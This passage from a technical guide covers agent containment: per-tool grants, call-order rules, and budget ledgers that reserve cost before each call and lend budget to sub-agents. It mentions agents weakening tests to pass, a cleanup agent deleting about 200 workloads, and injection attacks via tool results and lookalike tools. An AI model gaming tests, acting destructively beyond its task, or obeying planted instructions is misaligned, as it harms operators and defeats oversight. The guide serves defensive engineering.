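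Tools from an outside server can also change after someone approves them. A server that offered `read_issue` on Monday may add `delete_issue` on Tuesday, so the operator should approve individual tools rather than the whole server. The description of `read_issue` may change too, and the new text could contain an instruction to the model. Agent libOS fixes the tool descriptions in advance and checks the server's fingerprint again just before each call. If the registered details have changed, the old grants stop working.

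A fingerprint can't reveal every change to a tool, because whoever runs a remote server can change what the tool does without changing its description. For an operation that could do serious damage, the operator should have the host run the tool itself, as the upgrade job does for pushes.

### Rules about the order of calls

Some calls are safe only after others. The upgrade agent should push code only if that same code has passed the tests, and a tool list can't express that condition.

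Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, released in December 2025, for rules of this kind. Its language has terms such as *Before*, *After* and *Seq* (for a required sequence). In simplified form, the rule for the upgrade job would be:

*Before push(version c): run_tests(version d), with result "passed" and c = d*.

Without the last condition, one passing test run would permit every later push, whatever the agent had changed in between. The host would have to supply both version identifiers. Even then, the agent might pass the tests by weakening them, so the reviewer should look at changes in `tests` first.

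Agent-C records every call with its arguments and result. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record, then translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can all be true at once, checks whether any continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call before it runs.

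It then tries to get a permitted call from the model. With an open model, whose word-by-word probabilities are available, it can back up to the tool name or an argument and generate again from there. With a commercial model, it has to ask again from the beginning. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message.

*After* rules fit poorly with a lifetime cap. If an agent must close every file it opens, it hasn't broken that rule while it still has time to close them. But once the host ends the agent at 30 minutes, the agent can't close any that are still open. The host should therefore do any essential cleanup itself.

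Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Every agent with Agent-C followed the policies in all runs, which is nearly guaranteed because the system blocks calls that break the encoded rules. The share of tasks completed within policy is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in the shop and from 42.0% to 43.5% at the airline. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, it rose from 25.5% to 53.3% in the shop. Having to check a customer's identity first seems to have helped the weaker model do the job properly.

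Agent-C's gain over other rule systems was less consistent. Qwen3-32B completed 35.8% of airline tasks with Agent-C and 38.7% with AgentSpec, an earlier system. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B also took longer with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds compared with 333 without any guardrail, which would matter in a 30-minute job.

### What per-task limits achieve in tests

Progent also uses a solver, but to control changes in permissions. A language model writes rules for tool names and arguments from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. It may propose new rules as the job proceeds. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver accepts a new policy *P′* automatically only when

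*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Anything wider needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of banking, travel, Slack and office tools. Attacks on an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. In that test the system approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole job, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from a list written before the agent had read anything. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most failures there involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

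These results depend on good rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this point and warns that hostile tool results may lead the update step to loosen the limits. The solver detects the loosening, but this helps only if whoever handles the request rejects it.

AgentCap applies rules that people write in advance. Each approved request gets a signed token for one action on one resource. In the banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read. This check is useful when the right value differs from job to job and the operator can't fix it in the specification.

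Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
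| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from one run, so the small differences mean little. A fall of 3.1 points on AgentDojo is three tasks out of 97. The two researchers also had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the AgentDojo rules. An operator writing rules for tasks they haven't seen will probably block more legitimate work.

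Some attacks on GPT-4o got through because the rules didn't cover an argument or a source of text. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. In a separate small test, a baseline with only a lifetime and a call budget allowed eight calls before the budget ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and let the legitimate work finish.

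The same paper reran Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no attack, Progent's agent completed 68.0% of tasks and AgentCap's completed 78.4%. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it is plausible that Progent did worse because its generated rules often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated. An operator writing rules by hand can make the same mistake, for instance by permitting edits to only three named files when the old library is also used in a fourth.

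It is less clear how much of this protection newer models need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a pilot in which an unprotected newer agent followed none of 20 planted instructions. But in the AgentCap study, a third of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.4. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested carefully crafted instructions on four models and found average attack success rates of 90.55% and 79.05% for two kinds of agent. The rate evidently varies a lot with the model and the attack, and operators can't choose which attacks they face.

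### When the list is too short

The case for a broad set of tools is that nobody can foresee everything a job will need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* found that a list planned from the task description alone removed about 93% of attack success, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the list omitted. Those numbers come from replayed runs of an older agent, so the share may differ in live work. Still, an operator who runs a hundred jobs a day could expect around 15 of them to get stuck, and will be tempted to allow every tool.

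Agents complete fewer tasks when a system blocks them without helping them recover. In tests of *APPA* (2026), a system that controls where an agent's data may go, task completion dropped to 35.0% when the researchers removed its recovery plans.

A better answer is to let the agent ask for an addition. Suppose `datelib` 3 needs a newer version of Python, which the repository sets in its `Dockerfile`. The upgrade agent can't edit that file, so it calls a request tool that only sends the host the file name, the proposed edit and a reason. A reviewer checks whether the upgrade needs the edit or whether something the agent read during the job prompted it. If the reviewer approves the edit, the host issues a permission that covers only that edit, works once and expires when the job ends.

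Time spent waiting counts toward the agent's 30 minutes. If nobody answers in time, the agent can open its pull request with the work so far and say which change is missing. The operator can then start a new job with a longer tool list, for at most another $2.00.

Review works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them. Claude Code's prompts were frequent, and users almost always approved them. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates asked for wider permissions, and attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each of those requests. If upgrade jobs keep asking for the `Dockerfile`, the operator should add it to the specification, because reviewers will soon stop reading a request they always approve.

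## Metering each call and stopping before the limit

The upgrade job's $2.00 budget works only if the host can refuse a call before the money is spent. Ordinary software faults have taken agents over budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026 in 21 projects for building or running agents. The worst cost one user about $2,150. In another, Claude Code got stuck in a loop while compacting its context (replacing a long record with a summary), and the user spent $235 in four days.

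Khan, an independent researcher, searched public issue trackers on GitHub for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He considered only projects with at least 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give as a kind of bookmark. He kept 110 of 167 candidate reports: the 63 overruns, 28 reports in which maintainers acknowledge that their framework has no working spending cap, 14 requests for such a cap and five borderline cases.

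A second person, who had not seen Khan's labels, sorted the same reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests and statements by maintainers. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). But the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping by Khan. Readers can't reproduce it by filtering the published data on one column, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

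Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails, account for 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 involve missing or wrong cost figures, 13 involve a context that keeps growing, 12 involve a framework with no overall budget, and 11 involve work handed out to several agents. The remaining 25 involve storage, images and settings that a framework silently dropped. The ranking is approximate because the two raters agreed only moderately on these mechanisms (kappa 0.44), partly because one incident can have several. It covers the requests and admissions as well as the overruns.

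The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about spending, and he had no count of the runs that went well. The catalogue omits closed products, and 33 of its 110 reports come from the four LangChain projects, perhaps because so many people use them. He also checked 20 popular projects without filtering for budget complaints and found relevant reports in 12. This makes it less likely that selection explains the whole pattern, but it still doesn't show what share of runs go over budget. Several maintainers fixed their bugs within two days of a report, though at least one user had already paid by then.

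An attacker can run up the same kind of bill deliberately. OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption, meaning that an application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists it sixth in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, up from tenth in 2025. The poisoned source in Forcepoint's simulation is an example of such an attack. Singh told SC Media that without the ceiling of 500 calls, the bill could have been orders of magnitude higher than $10. The protected agent made only one call, so the simulation does not show whether it completed any useful research.

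Capping the length of each model reply doesn't prevent attacks that drive up an agent's costs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured cost increases of up to 658 times in runs with multiple calls.

### Reserve, send, settle

The first section gave the test *S + R + c ≤ B*: the sum spent, the open reservations and the most the new call can cost must together fit in the budget. The full procedure for a model call looks like this:

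```text
run(call):
    c = input_tokens * input_price + max_output_tokens * output_price
    atomically:
        if S + R + c > B: refuse
        R = R + c
        save (call_id, c, "reserved")
    save (call_id, "sent")
    reply = send(call, max_output_tokens)
    m = cost from the reply's usage record, or c if there is none
    atomically:
        R = R - c
        S = S + m
        save (call_id, "settled")
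```

The host sets the output maximum in the request, so the provider cuts the answer off there. Without that setting, the host can only guess *c*.

"Atomically" means that no other process can act between the check and the reservation. Suppose $0.30 remains and two calls arrive together, each costing up to $0.28. If the host checks both before it reserves money for either, both pass, and the agent can spend $0.56. Sub-agents that share a budget can cause the same race. A database transaction or a lock prevents it.

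If the measured cost exceeds the reservation, the host should record all of it, even when that takes *S* past *B*. It should then stop the job, because the estimate will probably be too low again.

Each entry also needs a job identity that the agent can't choose. Malhotra (2026) explains in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* that if callers name themselves, an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" can call itself "Sachin two" and start again. In his team's systems at Anthropic, a proxy outside the agent adds the identity to each request.

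Many products check the total only after a call returns, which is a serious weakness when one call can be very large, because the money has already been spent. Khan's catalogue includes a case in Mastra, an agent framework, in which a single model call used up to two million tokens. At $4 per million, two million tokens would cost $8, four times the upgrade job's budget. A host that reserves the cost before each call would refuse this one. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* likewise calls for checks before each invocation, placed outside the agent's control loop.

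Khan tested the difference on an agent in a retry loop with two cents to spend. Turn or step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, a cost-counting callback and a proxy that added up costs after each call all let the agent overspend in 30 of 30 runs. His own library, which reserves money before each call, never did. The test is less conclusive than the counts make it look, because the model ran with almost no randomness, so 30 runs amount to little more than one observation. Turn limits also aren't designed to cap spending, and on such a small budget even one extra call is a large overrun. The library also stayed within budget in all 160 runs at several levels of randomness, which is better evidence.

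The library is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This made no difference for a single agent, where a four-line Python counter using the same estimates also never overspent. An operator can therefore get the same benefit in any language by reserving budget before sending each call.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs for a fee, has used a similar order since 2015. It measures computing work in units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use, and the network sets aside payment for that amount before the program starts. The network then charges for each instruction and refunds the payment for any unused gas. If the gas runs out, the network undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee.

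Model calls are harder to price than Ethereum instructions because, as Khan notes, Ethereum's own rules set the cost of an instruction, while an outside provider determines the cost of a model call afterwards, using its own token counter and price list. So the host has to reserve an estimate. It also can't undo an email or a payment when the budget runs out, so it must refuse such an action before it begins.

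### A worked ledger

Take illustrative prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A call has 30,000 input tokens and may produce at most 8,000 output tokens. The host reserves

*30,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 8,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.12 + $0.16 = $0.28*.

The model produces only 1,500 output tokens, which cost $0.03. The call settles at $0.15, and the host releases the other $0.13. If the upgrade agent makes identical calls one after another, its ledger develops as follows:

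| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job starts | $0.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Host reserves for call 1 | $0.00 | $0.28 | $1.72 |
| Call 1 settles | $0.15 | $0.00 | $1.85 |
| Call 11 settles | $1.65 | $0.00 | $0.35 |
| Host reserves for call 12 | $1.65 | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| Call 12 settles | $1.80 | $0.00 | $0.20 |
| Host refuses call 13 | $1.80 | $0.00 | $0.20 |

The agent gets 12 calls and spends $1.80. The job specification also allows 40 model calls, but calls of this size use up the budget long before the agent reaches that number.

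If the agent makes these calls at the same time, only seven fit, because seven reservations take $1.96. The eighth should wait rather than fail, since the first seven will probably release money when they settle. A call can wait if *S + c* is within the budget and only the open reservations block it, but the host should refuse it if *S + c* alone exceeds the budget. Here the first seven calls settle at $1.05 in total, which leaves room for three more, then one, then one. The agent still gets 12 calls, but in four rounds.

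A host that checked only settled spending would let the agent exceed the $2.00 limit. After 13 calls, settled spending would be $1.95, so the host would allow a fourteenth call, bringing the total to $2.10. If the agent instead sent seven calls at once at that point, the host would allow them all, and the total would reach $3.91 if each cost the maximum.

The input for another call costs $0.12, which leaves $0.08 of the last $0.20 for output, enough for 4,000 tokens. The host can therefore allow one more call with the output maximum lowered to that number. The answer may break off in the middle of a tool call, and the host must never run an incomplete tool call.

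It is better to reserve money for the agent's last call. The upgrade agent needs at least one model call to ask for its pull request, and if the budget runs out before then, the company has paid for work that nobody sees. The host can set aside $0.20 at the start and tell the agent when only that reserve and the price of one ordinary call remain. The reserve has to grow with the context, because once the agent's record reaches 50,000 tokens, the input alone costs $0.20 and nothing is left to pay for an answer.

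### When nobody knows whether the call ran

Suppose the host sends a request and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The host can't tell whether the provider completed the work and billed for it or never received the request.

Agent libOS handles this with a protocol that Zhang divides into prepare, dispatch and settle. To prepare, the runtime makes the reservation and records what it intends to do, in one database transaction. After a last check, it sends the request, classifies the result as committed, failed or unknown, and settles the reservation. Because the written record comes before the request, a restarted host can work out how far it got:

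| The host's record | What may have happened | Charge | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | The host sent nothing | None | Treat the call as new |
| Reserved, and the host can prove it never began to send | The call did not run | None; release the full $0.28 | The agent may request it again |
| Sent, with no result | The call may have run | $0.28, unless a better measurement turns up | Look for a receipt, and do not repeat the call |
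| Result received, not yet settled | The call ran | The measured cost | Finish the settlement |

When a call's outcome is unknown, the host should charge the maximum, because any smaller figure could let total spending pass the budget. Three broken connections would therefore take $0.84 from the upgrade job's budget, although the provider may have billed for none of them. The host can return the difference if the provider's records later show what each call cost.

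A restart must not repeat a call whose outcome is unknown, because the first attempt may have succeeded. Repeating a model call may mean paying for it twice. Repeating a tool call can do more damage. The upgrade job could end up with two pull requests, and an agent that pays invoices could pay one twice. Restoring an old copy of the host's database would not reverse the payment.

Some services let the host settle the question by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies a repeated request as the same one, or by keeping a receipt that the host can look up. Agent libOS checks such a receipt only if the tool's author has supplied code to do so. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and in a supervised task the runtime stops and marks the job as needing a person's attention. The runtime never treats a timeout or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened.

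To test this, Zhang crashed worker processes at six points in the protocol and kept a separate record of what reached the provider. In all six cases the provider received the request no more than once, and a second restart changed nothing. The crashes were scripted and the provider was cooperative, so the results apply to the runtime's logic, not the reliability of real services.

Agent libOS reserves calls and tokens, and Zhang says its counters don't represent billing, so an operator who wants a dollar limit has to extend the design. One logical call can also involve several network attempts. In the tests with a real model, 189 calls took 195 attempts. If the provider bills for failed attempts, one reservation per call may be too small, so a ledger in dollars should reserve for every attempt.

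### How good the estimate has to be

The worked example assumes the host knows how many input tokens a call will use. In practice, the host often estimates this from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. The agent can overspend if the estimate is too low, and the host refuses calls that would have stayed within the limit if it is too high.

Khan's default method usually reserves more than a call costs. Across 5,190 calls it reserved 6.20 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.51, so some reservations must have been very large. An adaptive version, which adjusts its estimates, lowered the median to 2.11. Exact counting reserved about 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost but took 939 to 1,749 milliseconds per call. Over the upgrade job's 40 calls, that adds 38 to 70 seconds, which is tolerable in a 30-minute job but would be annoying in a live conversation.

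Applied to calls that cost $0.15 under the $2.00 budget, these ratios have the following effect:

| Reserved ÷ actual cost | Reserved per call | Calls at once | Calls in sequence | Spent in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (exact counting) | $0.17 | 12 | 13 | $1.95 |
| 1.87 (the worked example) | $0.28 | 7 | 12 | $1.80 |
| 2.51 (default method, median) | $0.38 | 5 | 11 | $1.65 |
| 6.20 (default method, mean) | $0.93 | 2 | 8 | $1.20 |

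A rough estimate does little harm when an agent makes one call at a time, because each settlement returns the excess, but it does much more harm to parallel work. The table also shows that an exact input count doesn't guarantee a close estimate. The worked example has an exact input count and still reserves nearly twice the cost, because nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. A ratio near 1.1 is possible only when answers come close to their maximum length.

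Khan also connected his library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and tested it on 40 tasks with a budget of five cents. The host served 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. He projects that all 40 tasks would have cost $0.073 without a cap.

Estimates that are too low are rarer but more dangerous. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubles the byte-based estimate. This was only just enough for requests with deeply nested tool descriptions, where the worst undercount he saw before doubling was a factor of 1.88. A Python simulation with a coarser estimate did overspend. The host should measure the complete request, including the tool descriptions, before sending it. Even then, a provider may add its own text after the request arrives or change its prices during a job.

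Hidden reasoning is a bigger threat to the bound. Some models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill for this reasoning although the user never sees it. Khan reports that the usual output maximum doesn't limit these tokens and that they can number 5 to 50 times the visible answer. In the worked example, five times the visible 1,500 tokens would bring the cost to $0.30, already above the reservation, and fifty times would bring it to $1.65. An operator should check the provider's documentation to see whether the model's output maximum includes reasoning. If it does, the formula holds as written. If it doesn't, the host needs to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning and add that amount to the reservation.

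Settlement also depends on the provider, because the host usually takes the measured cost from the provider's usage record. Users of the framework Pydantic AI have reported missing or wrong records, and there may be no record at all if the host cancels a reply halfway. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real usage, two-thirds of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls cut the average excess to 23%.

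A host can avoid this dependence by never releasing the unused part of a reservation. The upgrade job would then get only seven calls instead of 12, but that may be acceptable if the provider's usage records are unreliable. If the host does release the unused part, the procedure above charges the full reservation when a usage record is missing, and regularly comparing the records with the bill catches incorrect ones.

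### What to count

At Anthropic, a cleanup agent once deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. According to Malhotra, who works on the company's testing and merging systems, one stage of a pipeline produced an empty result, which removed the filter for unwanted jobs, so the selection matched everything. The deletions affected about 20 engineers, and some of the jobs were long training runs that may have had no saved progress. A dollar budget would not have prevented this, because deleting a job costs almost nothing.

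Every unit leaves some kind of harm uncapped:

| Unit | What it limits well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Model use, including a context that keeps growing | Differences in price: 31,500 tokens cost $0.15 in the worked example but $0.63 if all of them are output |
| Money | The combined cost of models and paid tools | Damage that costs nothing to do |
| Calls | Loops, and tools that do one small thing per call | The size of each call, which may read two million tokens or delete a whole folder |
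| Bytes | Bulk copying and full disks | The value of the data, since a password is only a few bytes long |
| Irreversible actions | Payments, emails and permanent deletions | Reversible harm that nobody notices, and any action the operator has classified wrongly |

A runtime therefore needs several counters. For each unit *u*, the host requires

*S<sub>u</sub> + R<sub>u</sub> + c<sub>u</sub> ≤ B<sub>u</sub>*,

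and it makes all the reservations in one atomic step or none of them. Otherwise a call that fits the money but not the byte limit would leave a stray reservation behind. Agent libOS keeps counts of this kind for model and tool calls, bytes read and written, and processor time, among others.

AWS recommends separate caps on tool calls because each one can incur two charges, one for the outside service and one for the tokens in the data it returns. It also advises limiting how fast the context grows. When the context nears the model's limit, the runtime can have it summarised, or compacted. Compaction takes a model call of its own and can get stuck in a loop, as the Claude Code case shows, so it has to count against the same budget.

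Irreversible actions are the hardest to count because the operator first has to decide which actions are irreversible. Malhotra asks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad a mistake would be. If the agent can undo the action and the damage would be acceptable, the host logs the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise somebody else has to approve it. For example, an agent may switch a new feature on and off for staff, but releasing it to customers requires a key the agent doesn't have.

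He also considers whether anyone would notice a mistake. His team's agent may turn a disabled software test back on, because if that was wrong, the build fails and someone notices. It may not disable a test. Disabling one is also easy to reverse, but if it was the wrong decision, every check would still pass and a bug would probably reach users before anyone turned the test back on.

The counter should also measure how much an action affects, not how many requests it takes. A single command with a bad filter could delete 200 workloads. The host can first list the matching workloads, count 200 units against the limit instead of one, and then delete only the workloads on that list, in case the matches change in the meantime.

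### Limits that refill

After the deletions, a neighbouring team at Anthropic capped deletes per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace (a named section of the computing cluster). An agent that reaches the cap has to wait until its allowance returns. Malhotra estimates that a limit like this would have stopped the cleanup agent after a few tens of workloads. People can override the cap in exceptional cases, but the override does not work inside an agent's session.

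A refilling limit controls speed, and over a long enough period it permits any amount of damage. Suppose an allowance holds at most *b* actions and refills steadily at *r* per hour. In *T* hours, an agent can perform at most

*b + rT*

actions. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 20, that means 30 deletions in a half-hour job. An agent that runs for a week could make 3,380. A simpler version resets the counter at the start of every hour, which lets an agent delete 20 items just before ten o'clock and 20 more just after.

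A total that never refills caps the damage however long the agent runs, but it doesn't limit pace, so a faulty loop can use up the whole amount before anyone can react. The total also stops a legitimate job that needs more. For a single job like the upgrade, the total should be the main limit, with a rate limit added for actions that a person might want to interrupt. A permanent service, such as an agent that watches for failed builds, can't run on a fixed total forever, so its operator has to rely more on rates and renew the total deliberately.

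AWS combines the two types. It recommends budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, with automatic cutoffs for runaway sessions. As spending nears the daily limit, the system slows requests rather than stopping them. This suits heavy but normal traffic, but an accounting agent stuck in a loop needs a cutoff, because slowing it would only delay its spending.

Rates can also reveal faults that no single limit catches. Malhotra's team counted how many investigations into failed jobs an agent opened each hour. One morning the count rose far above normal, which triggered an alert to the engineer on duty. Each investigation was reasonable on its own, but dozens of jobs had failed for the same reason, so the agent was repeatedly investigating the same fault. The team added a written instruction to look for a common cause first. Malhotra says such instructions work about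 80% of the time, which is enough to reduce duplicate work but far too low to protect a budget.

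## Keeping a budget from growing through sub-agents, retries and restarts

Even if a ledger prices every call correctly, a job can overspend if it receives more than one budget. This happens when an agent starts sub-agents, each with its own limit, when a failed step is retried with a fresh allowance, or when the host restarts and counts from zero.

### The conservation rule

The host has to treat money that an agent passes to a sub-agent as a loan. An agent's own spending plus its outstanding loans to its children must never exceed the budget it received. With open reservations included, the host checks for each agent that

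*S + R + L ≤ B*,

where *L* is the sum of the outstanding loans and the other letters mean what they did before.

Suppose a larger version of the upgrade job allows sub-agents. The agent has spent $0.45 of its $2.00 and lends $0.50 to each of three children. That commits $1.95, so $0.05 remains, and the host refuses a fourth loan of $0.50. If each child instead received a copy of the parent's $2.00 limit, the four agents could spend $8.00 in total. If each child could then start three more with the same limit, thirteen agents could spend $26.00.

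The rule works for a tree of any depth. A child can't spend or lend more than its loan, so the loan also limits what the child and all its descendants can spend together. The parent's account already counts that amount in full, so the host only has to check each loan against the lender's account and never has to add up the whole tree.

When a child ends, the host adds the child's spending to the parent's and frees the rest of the loan. If the first child used $0.20 of its $0.50, the parent's spending rises to $0.65, its loans fall to $1.00, and it has $0.35 free. Before doing this, the host must wait until the child's descendants have stopped and their calls have settled. Otherwise a late charge could arrive for money the parent has already lent to another child.

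### Two systems that lend budgets

A formal version of the rule appeared in January 2026. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, define a contract for an agent as

*C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)*.

*I* and *O* describe the input the agent accepts and the output it must deliver. *S* stands for skills, meaning the tools and abilities the agent may use, and *R* for its budgets, which can cover tokens, calls, searches, processor time and money. *T* gives a start time and a duration. *Φ* is a list of weighted success criteria, and the agent fulfils the contract when the combined weight of the criteria it has met reaches a set total. *Ψ* lists the events that end the contract whether or not the work is done. Every contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled.

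When agents share work, their total use of each resource has to stay within the system's budget. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% as a reserve and dividing the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or according to what the agents request, with a cap on each request. A $2.00 budget with a 10% reserve leaves $1.80 to divide. If one of three child agents has twice the work of each of the others, it gets $0.90 and they get $0.45 each. Any money a child agent doesn't spend returns to a common pool.

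Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics, with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer sharing 100,000 tokens. They report no violations of the conservation rule, meaning that the agents' allocations never added up to more than the total. But in one run, an agent allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. If the other two had used the remaining 60,000, the team would have spent 116,000.

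The system overspent because it received a call's token count only after the call returned. Reservations remove this weakness. Ye and Tan accept the late count as a limit of current model interfaces and say that contracts mainly protect against long series of calls. In Khan's comparison, where the program used the Agent Contracts check before each call, Agent Contracts stayed within budget.

The largest saving came when one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. On 70 programming problems, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The unlimited pair could go through six rounds, while the limited pair had three rounds, a budget of 50,000 tokens and prompts that reported how much remained. Since the limited pair used so little of its budget on average, most of the saving probably came from the shorter loop and the prompts. Without limits, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens,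 twice the average, so a few cases with very high use must account for much of the difference. The limited pair solved 37 problems and the unlimited pair 42, a gap that could be due to chance.

The two remaining experiments didn't involve delegation. In 24 exercises on writing crisis messages, agents with a quality threshold and an iteration limit used 23% fewer tokens for work of similar quality, and one agent without limits got stuck and delivered nothing. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with eight seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 30 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning solved 86%. A middle setting had a ten-second limit, but its runs averaged 12.5 seconds, so the limit can't have ended every run on time.

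In L3M, Amazon's research runtime, sub-agents also borrow their budgets, which are called fuel and counted in model calls. A person sets the first agent's fuel, and a parent lends part of its own when it starts a child. The runtime refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left. An agent that started with 40 calls, used nine and lent ten to each of three children can make one more call itself. When L3M retires an agent, it also retires all its descendants, deepest first, so no child keeps running on fuel borrowed from a retired agent.

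Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that, for one batch of loans, an agent and all its descendants can't spend more than that agent's budget. The theorem doesn't cover later loans or returned fuel, which would require a further invariant (a property that every step of the program preserves).

This gap matters because returns are easy to get wrong. If a child borrows ten calls, uses eight and ends, the parent should get two back. If faulty code returned all ten, the parent could lend them again, and ten such children could make 80 calls on a loan of ten. The theorem does not rule out this fault, so anyone building on this design should test repeated lending in particular.

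Because fuel counts only calls, an operator who cares about the bill needs to lend dollars or tokens as well.

### When children draw on one account

The host can let all the child agents draw on one shared budget instead of giving each a separate one. This wastes less, because one child can use what another doesn't need. But children that check the remaining budget at the same moment can together exceed it, unless the host uses atomic reservations to prevent this race.

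Khan wrote five versions of a program that runs three sub-agents at once, and ran each version 30 times with Claude Haiku 4.5. The budget was usually 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, though the program estimated 31 before each call. In the unsafe version, each sub-agent checked the shared balance, waited for the model's reply and only then recorded the cost, so all three checks passed before any sub-agent had recorded a cost.

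| Version | Budget | Children allowed to run | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter in Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter in Python, with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate budget for each child | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate budget for each child | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter in Rust, with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

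Khan mentions three safe versions in his summary but lists the four shown here in his results. The last used a much shorter prompt, so its spending can't be compared with theirs.

The third row shows the problem with dividing a small budget. Each child received 20 units but needed to reserve 31, so none could start, although the full 60 units would have covered two calls. The locked counter let one child run and refused the other two. After the first call settled, 37 units were free, so a second child could have run if the program had made it wait instead of refusing it.

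These runs show how the race works, but not how common it is in real programs. Khan built the unsafe version for the test, and the 30 runs were nearly identical, as in his retry-loop test. He also tried budgets of 50, 69 and 100 units. The unsafe program exceeded the budget only when it was smaller than the 69 units that three calls use, so a team that tests with a generous budget would not notice the problem.

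The separate Rust budgets rely on ownership, a rule that Rust's compiler checks before a program can run. Each value has one owner, and code that passes the value on can't use it afterwards. Khan's budget type can't be copied. To lend money, the program splits a budget into two smaller ones that add up to the original, which then no longer exists. Khan translated the race into three Rust programs, and the compiler rejected them all. One tried to give the same budget to two children, one tried to copy it, and one tried to keep using the parent's budget after the split.

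A correctly locked counter kept spending within the limit just as well as ownership did. Ownership also protects against programmer mistakes, because the Rust compiler rejects the equivalent of a forgotten lock, which in Python would leave a program that usually works. This helps in a host that several people will edit over the years. A small drawback is that if a child crashes while holding its budget, the job can lose that money. Total spending still stays within the limit, but the remaining agents have less to spend.

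The compiler's check covers only one program's source code. It can't stop a second process from spending under the same limit, or code that has the provider's key from calling the provider directly. Khan also doesn't prove that the compiled program preserves everything the source guarantees. For most operators, whose frameworks are written in Python, a small ledger service with atomic reservations is more practical.

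### Retries without a fresh budget

Taking each sub-agent's budget out of its parent's doesn't limit total use if a failed step can restart with a new budget. An attacker who can make tools fail could then trigger repeated failures and get a new budget each time. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed the runtime in *Bounded Autonomy* around this problem.

Before the job starts, the host fixes a graph of the job's steps. For a customer who wants to return a purchase, the steps might be to find the order, check that it qualifies and issue the refund. The graph sets the order of the steps and gives each one a list of allowed tools, a completion test the agent can't see, and a token budget. The agent may plan freely within a step, but it can't add steps, because each new step would come with its own token budget and so increase the total.

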